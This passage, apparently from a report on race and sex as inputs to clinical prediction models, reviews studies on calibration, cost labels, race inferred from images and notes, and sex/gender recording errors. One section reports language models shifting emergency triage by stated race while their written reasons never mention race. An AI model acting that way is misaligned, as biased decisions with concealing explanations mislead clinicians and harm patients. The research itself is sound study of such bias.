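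Under-recording alone can't easily explain these results. In the invented example, a recorded relative still triples the risk in group A, whereas in the study it had no predictive value for Black participants. Some reports of affected relatives may also have been wrong, and Zink and colleagues accept that other statistical effects may contribute. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because the race term itself contributed to the improved predictions. Among people who reported no affected relative, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer, which the researchers attribute partly to unequal screening, care and environments. The correction improves predictions whatever the cause, but a hospital that took better family histories might need less correction.

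### Gains for some groups and costs for others

Adding race can move errors from one group to another. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

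The table compares a model without race with one that included race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. Both flag patients whose predicted risk of recurrence is above 5%. False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flags. Net benefit weighs the recurrences found against the false alarms and is given as a percentage of the best possible score.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
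|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The model that included race missed fewer recurrences in every minority group than the model without it, and was better calibrated for Black patients. Khor and colleagues correctly conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. But it also missed more than twice as many recurrences among White patients and gave more false alarms in every other group. Net benefit fell slightly overall and also fell for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone up closely would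 have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than with either model.

The groups are also small. About 61 Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people. When the researchers let the effect of every input differ by race, calibration worsened, especially for this group, which suggests the model was fitting noise.

### The case for withholding race

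A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes finishing a careful visit and then seeing an on-screen prompt, "Black, White, or other?" The heart-risk calculator required an answer, so the doctor had to ask or guess. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Jessica Cerdeña and another critic object that doctors legitimize the concept of race when they use it. Manski and John Mullahy see the use of race as a temporary measure that doctors can drop once researchers have better data on factors such as exposure to pollution.

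Manski's *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common objections to using race in prediction: race is social and not biological, nobody has shown that it causes the illness, using it may worsen inequities, and many people find it offensive. Manski answers that the first two have no bearing on whether race predicts illness. That seems right, since ZIP codes are also a social invention and predict a good deal. But the other two concern the consequences of using race, so any calculation of whether patients end up better off should include them.

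Some people object on principle to giving a model race, because they think two patients with the same clinical features should get the same care. Khor and colleagues call this fairness in treatment and contrast it with fairness in outcome, which can justify giving more to a group that would otherwise do worse. Better data can't settle which kind of fairness matters more.

The worry about inequity is strongest when the label records clinicians' decisions, as at Halden Street, because a model can then use race to reproduce unequal treatment. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained the same neural network with and without race on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Lett and colleagues used in 2025. In the 376,211 visits they kept, 28.6% of visits by Black patients and 43.4% of visits by White patients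 ended in admission, a smaller gap than in Lett and colleagues' selection from the same database.

Adding race to the model lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. Licoppe and colleagues call these changes large after dividing each by a standard deviation. Their figures imply a standard deviation of only two to four points, so they can't have been comparing the changes with the full spread of patients' predicted chances.

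Of every 1,000 visits by Black patients, about 284 ended in admission. The model with race correctly flagged 29 fewer of these than the model without race, and wrongly flagged 31 fewer of the other 716. Accuracy for all patients stayed at 76.8%. If doctors made the right decisions, adding race just meant fewer false alarms and more missed admissions. If they admitted too few Black patients, some of the 31 visits no longer flagged were by people who needed a bed. Leaving race out doesn't correct errors in the label, however. Without it, the model still found only 54% of Black patients' admissions, compared with 65% of White patients'.

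A race field may also be too crude or too often wrong to be useful. The older US heart-risk equations have only a Black version and a White version, and the guidelines let doctors use the White one for everyone else. Errors at registration reduce the benefit further. In the earlier example of misrecorded groups, a model without race would give everyone a risk of 11%. With the faulty field, 800 members of group A would get 18.2%, much closer to their true 20%, but so would 180 members of group B, whose true risk is 10%. A field with such errors still improves predictions on average, but it makes them worse for the people it misclassifies.

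### How many decisions change

Coots and colleagues accept that race improves predictions, but ask how much the improvement is worth. Ideally, doctors set the treatment threshold at the level of risk where the benefits of treatment equal its drawbacks. A better prediction then matters only if it moves a patient across the threshold. Patients who cross it but whose risk is close to it gain little, because the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal for them.

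Suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, and a model without race underestimates the risk of everyone in group A by 2 percentage points. Including race corrects the error.

| Score without race | True risk | Patients | Treated without race | Treated with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 500 | No | No |
| 6% | 8% | 250 | No | No |
| 9% | 11% | 100 | No | Yes |
| 13% | 15% | 150 | Yes | Yes |

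Including race corrects all 1,000 predictions but changes only 100 decisions. If treating a patient who would otherwise fall ill has a benefit of 1, then treating any patient has a harm of 0.1, because harms and benefits balance at a risk of 10%. The net benefit of treating a patient is therefore the true risk minus this threshold. Treating the 100 extra patients brings a benefit of 11 and a harm of 10, for a net gain of 1. Treating the 150 patients whom both models select brings a benefit of 22.5 and a harm of 15, for a net gain of 7.5.

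In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues compared three tools that doctors already use with versions that leave out race. They approximated those versions by averaging each tool's predictions across racial groups.

| | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from race |
|---|---|---|---|
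| Statins for heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000. In the earlier diabetes study, 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people would get the same screening advice with or without race. If a screening costs $100, including time off work, using race is worth about $1.50 per person on average, with nearly $8 for Asian Americans and about 5 cents or less for Black and Hispanic people. By this calculation, if using race caused the average patient more than $1.50 worth of discomfort or lost trust, it would do more harm than good.

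These results partly answer Manski. Race improves decisions, but often by so little that the drawbacks of using it can outweigh the gain. However, the study of three tools assumes that the predictions with race are correct, and its main results also assume that finding a case is worth the same for everyone. A small gain per person can also add up to a large one across a country.

But removing race can change many decisions. In the mammogram study, the share of all Black women at intermediate or high risk fell from 58.5% to 24.1% when the researchers removed race, so at least a third of Black women changed category. Race had a large effect in that model, and the model's cut-offs are percentiles of risk in the screened population. There is no particular reason to think that benefits and drawbacks balance at a percentile, so those women may have had a lot to lose.

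Rationing also changes the calculation. Suppose the treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2%, but the hospital has places only for people scored above 10%. A patient with a true risk of 11% who misses out loses 9 points of net benefit, instead of the 1 point they would lose if treatment were worthwhile only above 10%. If the corrected model gives 100 such patients in group A the places of 100 patients in group B whose true risk is 9%, group A gains 9 points per patient and group B loses 7, so the hospital's patients as a whole gain only 2 points per reassigned place.

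Coots and colleagues estimate that if only people with a heart risk above 12% could get statins, using race would raise the net benefit per 10,000 Black patients by about 80, from 533. Lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients would lose priority. When treatment is rationed, leaving race out can therefore seriously harm a high-risk group, but much of the group's gain from including it comes from other patients.

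### Replacing race

If race predicts an illness only because it is correlated with poverty, pollution or poor care, a model with good measures of those things would not need race. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) recommend that clinical tools consider social and environmental factors, and object to using race as a proxy for biology. The evidence that social measures can replace race as a predictor is mixed.

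The best-known attempt to replace race is PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that the American Heart Association released in 2023. PREVENT has no race term, but doctors can add an index of deprivation in the patient's ZIP code. The index is optional and the equations also include kidney function, so PREVENT's overall performance doesn't show that the index makes up for the missing race term. The index also has the same value for everyone in a ZIP code, so it can't capture any difference in risk between Black and White people who live there.

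Two heart-failure studies more directly support adding social data to a model. Were and colleagues describe a model by Segar and colleagues that predicts death in hospital. Its predictions for Black patients improved when it received social data such as location, income, wealth, language and education. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, cite another study, in which social data made a model fairer without reducing its accuracy. That study measured fairness by whether the model labelled ethnic groups as high risk at similar rates, which is not a sign of accuracy if their risks differ. To show that social data can replace race, researchers would also need to compare the model with one that includes race.

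Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, linked 54,380 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-IV to as many as 1,327 social measures of patients' home counties, including income, education and use of food stamps. Adding these measures to the medical record did not help models rank patients by their risk of death in hospital, death within a year or readmission within 30 days. A second test, on readmission among patients across the United States, had the same result.

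Yang and colleagues made 27 comparisons for Black patients with diabetes, using different outcomes, records and county datasets. Calibration improved significantly in two and got worse in three. The researchers had data on smaller areas but used counties to protect patients' privacy, and a county average describes few residents well. A patient's neighbourhood may also matter less once the patient is critically ill. Like the heart-failure studies, this one added social data without substituting it for race.

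Even data on individuals, which should work better than county averages, can fail to fully replace race. Coots and colleagues built another diabetes model without race, whose inputs included each person's income, insurance, food security, waist size and family history of diabetes. Its predictions were still miscalibrated by race. Similarly, in the colorectal cancer study, family history remained more predictive for White participants after the researchers accounted for education, income and insurance.

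Clinical information can sometimes replace race in a model. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection, and recommends collecting urine with a catheter if the chance is at least 2%. The 2018 version included whether the child was Black. In 2022 its developers replaced this with earlier urinary tract infections and whether the fever had lasted 48 hours. The new version catches about 96% of infections, compared with 95% before, and rules out the same share of children without one as the old version did.

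Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version detects infections more equally in Black and other children. It changed the advice for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly towards using a catheter, and for 43 of 180 others, mostly away from it. That is about a quarter of decisions, far more than in the three tools that Coots and colleagues examined, but the average expected benefit to the children hardly changed (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, on the study's scale), as expected from the threshold argument. The scale is based on what insurers and patients pay, so it may undercount a baby's distress, and 292 children may be too few to detect a modest effect.

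None of these replacements measures racism itself, as Lett and colleagues call for. Income, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation are at most effects of racism, and the duration of a fever is unrelated to it. UTICalc shows that a model can omit race without measuring racism, which is reasonable for a tool that only has to predict. Coots and colleagues cite the 2022 framework's proxy claim in support of including race, although the framework takes no position on whether to include it.

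### Which choice suits which decision

When a doctor and patient decide together about a treatment such as a statin, and the threshold is set where benefits and drawbacks balance, leaving race out of the model usually does patients little harm. A hospital can reasonably omit it to keep their trust. It should first count how many decisions would change in each group, because an average can hide a larger effect on one group, as with Asian Americans and diabetes.

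The evidence favours including race when the label is a disease, the race field is reasonably accurate and leaving race out would change the care of many people in a high-risk group. Advanced breast cancer is the clearest example. The developer should keep looking for a replacement, and can drop race once the new inputs make each group's predictions match its observed rates. The same applies when a hospital rations treatment by risk, but more is at stake, and the hospital also has to justify the choice to the patients who lose their places.

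Race is harder to defend as an input when the label is a past decision. Coots and colleagues warn that if the label is biased, adding race may make the model's errors worse. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to checking such a model than to making its predictions. Race is also a doubtful input when a model predicts outcomes in order to set payments that reward performance. According to Healthcare Economist's summary of an article by Anirban Basu, race may then stand in for differences in the effort put into different groups, and including it makes discrimination worse.

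*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for keeping race as an input, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to include it. Halden Street would have difficulty meeting that burden for its admission model. The model's label is a clinician's decision, and in the closest published test, adding race did not improve overall accuracy and made the model miss more Black and Hispanic patients. The hospital should therefore use race only to check the model.

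## How models pick up race without a race field

Halden Street can delete the race column from its admission model. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and object that most of the remaining data are biased too. Deletion can fail in two ways. The label may measure what the hospital cares about less well for one racial group than for another, so that even a model with no information about race treats the groups unequally. Or the remaining inputs may predict race so well that the model behaves much as if it still had the column.

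### Cost as a label for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year.

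At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctors decided. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The Black group included anyone who identified as Black, while the White group included only people who identified as White and named no other race or ethnicity.

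| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients, and at the threshold for automatic entry they had 26% more chronic conditions.

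The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a White patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get appointments. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $12,000 a year. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

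In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest transport, work and child care as possible barriers, along with discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system, but they could not separate these causes with their data.

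None of this requires the algorithm to infer anyone's race. Adding a race field would probably have changed little, because the cost predictions were already about right for both groups. The fault lies in the label, which measured spending when the health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. Lett and colleagues ask researchers to justify how they measure race, but here the label needed justifying.

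### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total cost, another the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was less effective at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice in some respects, because the programmes exist partly to save money.

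News reports and later papers often quote a larger figure from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the threshold. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the problem than as a forecast of the share a new label would produce.

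Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year versus 4.9). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the new label still understates their need, though by less than cost does.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, and the study's test could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

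After the study, its researchers offered to help remove bias from other health algorithms for free, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in KFF's podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* Outsiders have trouble measuring that progress because companies rarely let researchers examine their algorithms. Runquist thinks US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect bias.

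### Race in medical images

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that image models can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot reliably do. The journal version came out in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, and researchers usually cite the work under her name. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a Black patient as more likely to be Black than a patient of another race. Guessing would score 0.5.

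| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it trained on | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from another collection | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.84 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| The patient's diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |

The models worked almost as well on X-rays from elsewhere (second row), so they were probably not relying only on one hospital's machines or habits. Some well-known average differences between groups, in build, breast tissue and illness, carry far too little information to account for the result (last three rows). Taking bone density out of the X-rays made little difference (0.96 and 0.94). The models could also still predict race when the researchers cropped the images, degraded them, or filtered out coarse or fine detail.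 The researchers did not find out what information the models were using.

A model might pick up race while learning another task. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues took a model they had trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze everything except its last layer, and replaced that layer with a new one trained to predict race. The score was 0.86, so the features the model had developed for finding disease also held a good deal of information about race. But the researchers had to train the new layer on patients' recorded race to extract that information, so the test doesn't show that the original model used it in its diagnoses.

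### Race in nurses' notes

In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They collected nursing notes for about 58,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia in New York, and deleted words such as "Black", "African-American", "White" and "Caucasian". For Columbia, they also removed neighbourhoods and area codes. Models still distinguished Black patients from White patients, with a score of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

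With text, unlike images, researchers can look at what gives race away. Several kinds of word pointed to one group or the other:

| Kind of clue | Towards Black | Towards White |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | "sickle", "asthma", "hypertension" | "hypothyroidism", "anxiety" |
| Religion and background | "Baptist", "Bible" | "Russian", "kosher", "Hebrew" |
| Skin | "Mongolian" (an old name for a birthmark) | "pale", "reddened", "bruising" |
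| Family and manner | "members" (as in "family members"), "difficult", "demanding" | "husband", "spouse" |

Some of these words are close to explicit labels, so the redaction was incomplete. But the score in Boston was still 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race. Differences in illness are to be expected in accurate notes. The skin words are more worrying, because bruises and redness should be no rarer in Black patients, and nurses may be missing them on darker skin. Other words may reflect how staff regard patients and their families. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. When the researchers added "Loving and caring" to an excerpt from a Black patient's note, one model changed its answer from Black to White.

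Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess race from ten redacted notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. The researchers conclude that people can't supervise a model for this kind of bias by reading the same notes. That may be true, but the comparison with the models is unfair. The model had classified four of the ten notes correctly and four incorrectly, and its predictions were uncertain for the other two, so it would also have scored about 50% on them. The best models also used all of a patient's notes.

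A simulation in the same paper shows how race in the notes could affect care. The researchers took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned an imaginary painful condition to half of each group. They then invented treatment decisions in which White patients with the condition were treated more often, and trained a model to predict those decisions from the redacted notes. A gap of 10 percentage points in the invented decisions led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10.

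Without a race field, the model could only partly infer race, so about a third of the unfairness remained. The harm also depended on the biased label. If the label had been a disease that was really more common in one group, the same clues might have made predictions more accurate, as a race field sometimes does. Halden Street's label records clinicians' decisions, so adding nurses' notes to its inputs should be expected to cause similar harm.

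### What "race" means in these tests

In each of these tests, the right answer was the race in the patient's record, so a score of 0.97 means a model is good at predicting which box someone ticked at registration. Researchers who fill in missing race data from disease codes deliberately use the same kind of signal.

Banerjee and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and the X-ray results are compatible with that definition. A model's ability to predict race from an image does not prove that race is biological, since a ZIP code predicts race too. People who tick the same box for race tend to share some ancestry, living conditions and experience of medical care, and any of these could leave traces in an image. If the signal is inherited anatomy, a hospital can do little about it, but if part of it comes from how technicians position patients or set the machine,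 the hospital can standardise its procedures.

The tests also left out the people whom the race categories fit worst. Banerjee and colleagues excluded Hispanic and Latino patients because hospitals had coded them inconsistently, and Adam and colleagues kept only patients recorded as Black or White. In such a test, no single label is correct for a patient with one Black and one White parent. Models can infer the race field from other data, but the inferred categories are as crude as the recorded ones.

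### Language models and a stated race

Language models can take a patient's record as plain text, in which race may be one word in a sentence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested the effect of that word. They turned 120 real emergency visits from the Boston database MIMIC-IV-ED into short descriptions and made five versions of each. One version left out race, beginning, for example, "A 47-year-old male presents", and the other four added "Black", "White", "Hispanic" or "Asian" before "male". The versions were otherwise identical, as in the résumé experiment, but with a language model in place of the employer.

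The models had to assign a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and decide on tests, admission and pain relief. Answering alone, each of the five models gave the Black and White versions different triage levels in 6% to 11% of comparisons. Some differences would arise because the models' answers vary at random between attempts, but random variation should make each version the more urgent one equally often. Instead, Llama 3.3 rated the Black version more urgent in 99 cases and the White version more urgent in 11. The most even split, with Phi-4, was 63 to 26.

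Teams of models also made such errors in tests by Wang and colleagues, although some developers hope that teams will cancel them out. In each team, five copies of the same model answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some or all of the other copies' decisions. A final step used these answers to make the team's decision. The researchers tested five models with four patterns of which copies could read which answers, running each combination three times, for a total of 60 runs. The teams rated the Black version more urgent on average in 57 runs, and the two versions tied in the other three. A team with one model from each family also tended to rate the Black version more urgent.

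The average shift was small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level depending on the model and the pattern, which is equivalent to moving two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. The models' ordinary errors were far larger, averaging 0.7 to 1.0 levels on the 60 cases with a reference level. The 60 runs are also weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be, because they all used the same 120 cases from one hospital, and a few borderline patients could have shifted the same way each time. The models are open, have 14 to 70 billion parameters, and are well behind the best systems of late 2026, which may respond differently.

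Adding a fairness instruction at the final step or hiding the race word from that step changed the gap by at most 0.02 of a level, because the team members' triage levels already reflected race. Telling every team member to watch for its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In two models that gave written reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", since each decision looks reasonable on its own and the difference appears only when someone compares the versions.

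Wang and colleagues' preferred remedy gives each of the five team members a different racial version of the same patient. When every member could read all the others' answers, the gap between the members who saw the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. However, the team makes only one decision per patient, so that decision cannot differ by race, regardless of any gap between members. Leaving the race word out for every patient is a simpler way to achieve this, and Wang and colleagues found that it hardly affected accuracy. They argue that their method could still help when other details in the text reveal race, but they did not test this.

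### Bias, learned epidemiology or both

Wang and colleagues consider the shift harmful even though it gives Black patients faster care. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up delays another, and unnecessary tests carry risks. They object most to care depending on who the patient is rather than on what the patient needs.

One could defend the models with Manski's general argument about race, that identity can be evidence of need. They may have learned real epidemiology from medical text. If Black patients with a given complaint and vital signs are more likely to have a serious illness, a slightly more urgent level is correct for them. Wang and colleagues reply that accuracy was about equal for the Black and White versions. But both versions described the same patients, with the same reference levels, and over nine in ten decisions did not change, so accuracy would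 have been nearly equal whether or not race carried useful information.

Some evidence suggests that epidemiology is not the whole explanation. The language models also rated the Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than the White version in 19 and 18 of the 20 combinations, respectively. Differences in disease rates are unlikely to point the same way for three such different groups across a mixed set of complaints. When Licoppe and colleagues trained an admission model on records from the same hospital, adding race had the opposite effect, lowering Black patients' predicted chance of admission. The language models may have learned that patients from minorities need extra attention, either from text about unequal care or from training meant to prevent it. This would fit the finding that warnings about bias widened the gap, but nobody has tested it here.

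Swapping the race stated in a patient's record cannot show whether it carries information, because at most one version of each patient is true. A better test would give the model each patient's real race and check its answers against what happened next. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study at UT Southwestern Medical Center with a suitable design. The researchers paired emergency patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models whom to see first. They then changed a single stigmatising detail in the record, which pushed some of the high-risk patients down the queue. That detail was not race, but the same pairs could be used to test it. Stated race would carry information if knowing it for both patients helped the models identify the one who later got worse, but not if it simply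 led them to move Black patients up regardless of outcome.

Halden Street could run a simpler check on its own records. Suppose it finds 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients with chest pain whose records otherwise match, and 5% of each group deteriorated within a day. There would be no medical reason for a model to give the Black patients more urgent levels. If 8% of the Black patients and 5% of the White patients had deteriorated, some shift would be justified for chest pain. The hospital should repeat the check for other complaints, because a model could learn a real difference in chest pain risk and wrongly apply it to Black patients with sprained ankles.

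Even a difference in how often patients deteriorate would need careful interpretation, since Black patients might get worse more often because they waited longer. Until someone has done this work, the hospital has little reason to state race in the text it gives a triage model. It should still compare the model's decisions across groups, because the rest of the text may reveal race.

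## The parallel with sex and gender

Halden Street's admission model also receives each patient's sex, as M or F. In *Sex trouble*, Albert and Delano (2022) argue that this field is no simpler than race, though developers tend to treat it as simpler. They write that sex in a health record is more like "family history" than like age. A family history depends on who asked, what the patient knew and what staff wrote down. Albert and Delano, citing Lett and colleagues, say the comparison also holds, to some extent, for race and ethnicity.

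### What the sex field records

Sex usually refers to chromosomes, gonads, anatomy and hormone levels, and gender to how people see themselves and how others treat them. Albert and Delano write "sex/gender" where the two cannot be cleanly separated, for instance because social roles affect the body. They argue that medicine has long assumed sex and gender to be binary (each has two options), static (neither changes during a person's life) and concordant (everyone recorded as male at birth is a man, and everyone recorded as female is a woman).

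Each assumption fails for some patients. Intersex people have chromosomes or anatomy that fit neither standard pattern. Albert and Delano cite estimates that 1.7% to 4% of the population is intersex, though the number is hard to determine. Transgender people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Some take hormones or have surgery and many do not, so knowing that a patient is transgender is not enough to infer the patient's hormone levels.

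Albert and Delano name three errors that follow from these assumptions. One is sex confusion, which is uncertainty about which of several things a sex field holds. An F might be the sex recorded at birth, on a driving licence or by an insurer. Hospitals have added fields to separate these, but staff often leave them empty. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of 1.5 million adults at Mass General Brigham in which every record had a legal sex, but only 20% had a gender identity or a sex assigned at birth. Among nearly 400,000 primary-care patients in Ontario, 0.8% had a recorded gender identity.

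The new fields can also contradict one another. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes nine patients whose entries for legal sex, sex at birth and gender identity did not clearly fit together. After reading the charts, the researchers judged six of them to be cisgender. One was a woman whose record listed her husband's first name as her preferred name. Such errors matter because few patients are transgender. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients are transgender, with correct records, and clerks enter the wrong sex at birth for 1% of the rest. Almost half of the 1,990 patients who appear to be transgender would then be cisgender.

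Sex obsession is the belief that sex assigned at birth is the variable that matters for most questions. Albert and Delano argue that when US health systems added a gender identity field, the main purpose was to keep track of transgender patients' "real" sex. Staff could use the new field to address patients correctly, but they went on inferring facts about patients' bodies from their sex at birth. The Veterans Health Administration ran a campaign to persuade transgender patients not to change their recorded sex at birth. Sex at birth is an unreliable guide to cisgender patients' bodies too. In an earlier version of their paper, Albert and Delano point out that women before and after menopause are all recorded as F but have very different oestrogen levels.

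Sex/gender slippage means using one concept in place of the other. A clear example is a 2017 model by Walsh and colleagues that predicted suicide attempts from records at Vanderbilt's medical centre and reported that "gender" was a significant predictor. Vanderbilt did not begin collecting gender identity until 2017, so the researchers had almost certainly used the sex field and called it gender. The distinction matters because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide. Suppose 1% of the patients recorded as F are transgender and have a risk of 4%, while the others have a risk of 1%. A model that receives only the F predicts 1.03% for all of them, which is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but only about a quarter of the transgender patients' true risk.

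Albert and Delano reviewed 28 machine-learning papers published since 2016 that used adults' health records. Almost all included a male/female variable, and most did not meaningfully distinguish sex from gender. They found the papers through Google Scholar and by following references, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. One of the papers, on COVID-19 care in Spain, appears to have taken sex from the record and explained differences between male and female patients partly by oestrogen and partly by women's caring duties. Either explanation could be right, but a recorded M or F is not enough to tell which.

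The errors can combine in the models that several groups have built to find patients who should be offered PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The model by Marcus and colleagues identified no cases among women, and a male sex marker was one of its six most predictive inputs. A transgender woman recorded as M would receive a higher score than one who had changed her record to F, even if their risks were the same.

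### The counterparts for race

Albert and Delano do not match their errors with errors about race one by one, but each has a close counterpart.

| Error | With sex | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the field | An F may be the sex at birth or the sex on a licence | "Black" may be a patient's answer or a clerk's guess |
| Treating the field as ground truth | Doctors infer hormone levels from an M | Doctors infer muscle mass or ancestry from "Black" |
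| Slippage | A paper calls the sex field "gender" | A column headed "Ethnicity" holds racial groups |

*Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research* (Boulicault, Gompers and colleagues, 2025) defines sex essentialism as treating sex-related biology as the main cause of differences between women and men, and likens researchers' duty to counter it to their duty to counter race essentialism. *Reconsidering the use of race, sex, and age in clinical algorithms* (Panagides and Keim-Malpass, 2025) discusses the three variables together. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool as a Data-Driven Approach* proposes questions for journal editors, starting with who assigned race and which options they had. Editors could ask the same questions about sex.

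Sex and race differ in a way that the middle row of the table does not show. Medicine has mostly treated the sex observed at birth as ground truth. For race, best practice is to accept what patients report, which is closer to how a hospital should record gender identity. Reformers who want doctors to rely less on sex at birth and researchers who want clerks to stop guessing race are both asking for self-report. But self-report measures neither a patient's hormone levels nor how a nurse perceives the patient.

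### How many clinical tools use sex

In *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tools on MDCalc, a website where doctors look up risk scores and formulas. Of 602 tools, 112 (18.6%) used sex or gender. Fewer than half of these came with any text justifying its use, and developers had updated only five since creating them. Martinez and colleagues found that epidemiologists seldom justify their use of race either.

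An earlier summary of the audit, *Exploring the Inclusion of Gender/Sex in Clinical Algorithms*, separates tools that "adjust" from tools that "norm". A tool that adjusts includes sex directly in its calculation, as the kidney equations do with a multiplier. A tool that norms uses sex to interpret another input. Suppose a laboratory flags haemoglobin as low when it is below 13 for patients recorded as M and below 12 for those recorded as F. A transgender man who takes testosterone and has a reading of 12.5 would be flagged as low if he is recorded as M but not if he is recorded as F. A machine-learning model that receives the flag instead of the reading still receives information from the sex field, even if its developers deleted the sex column.

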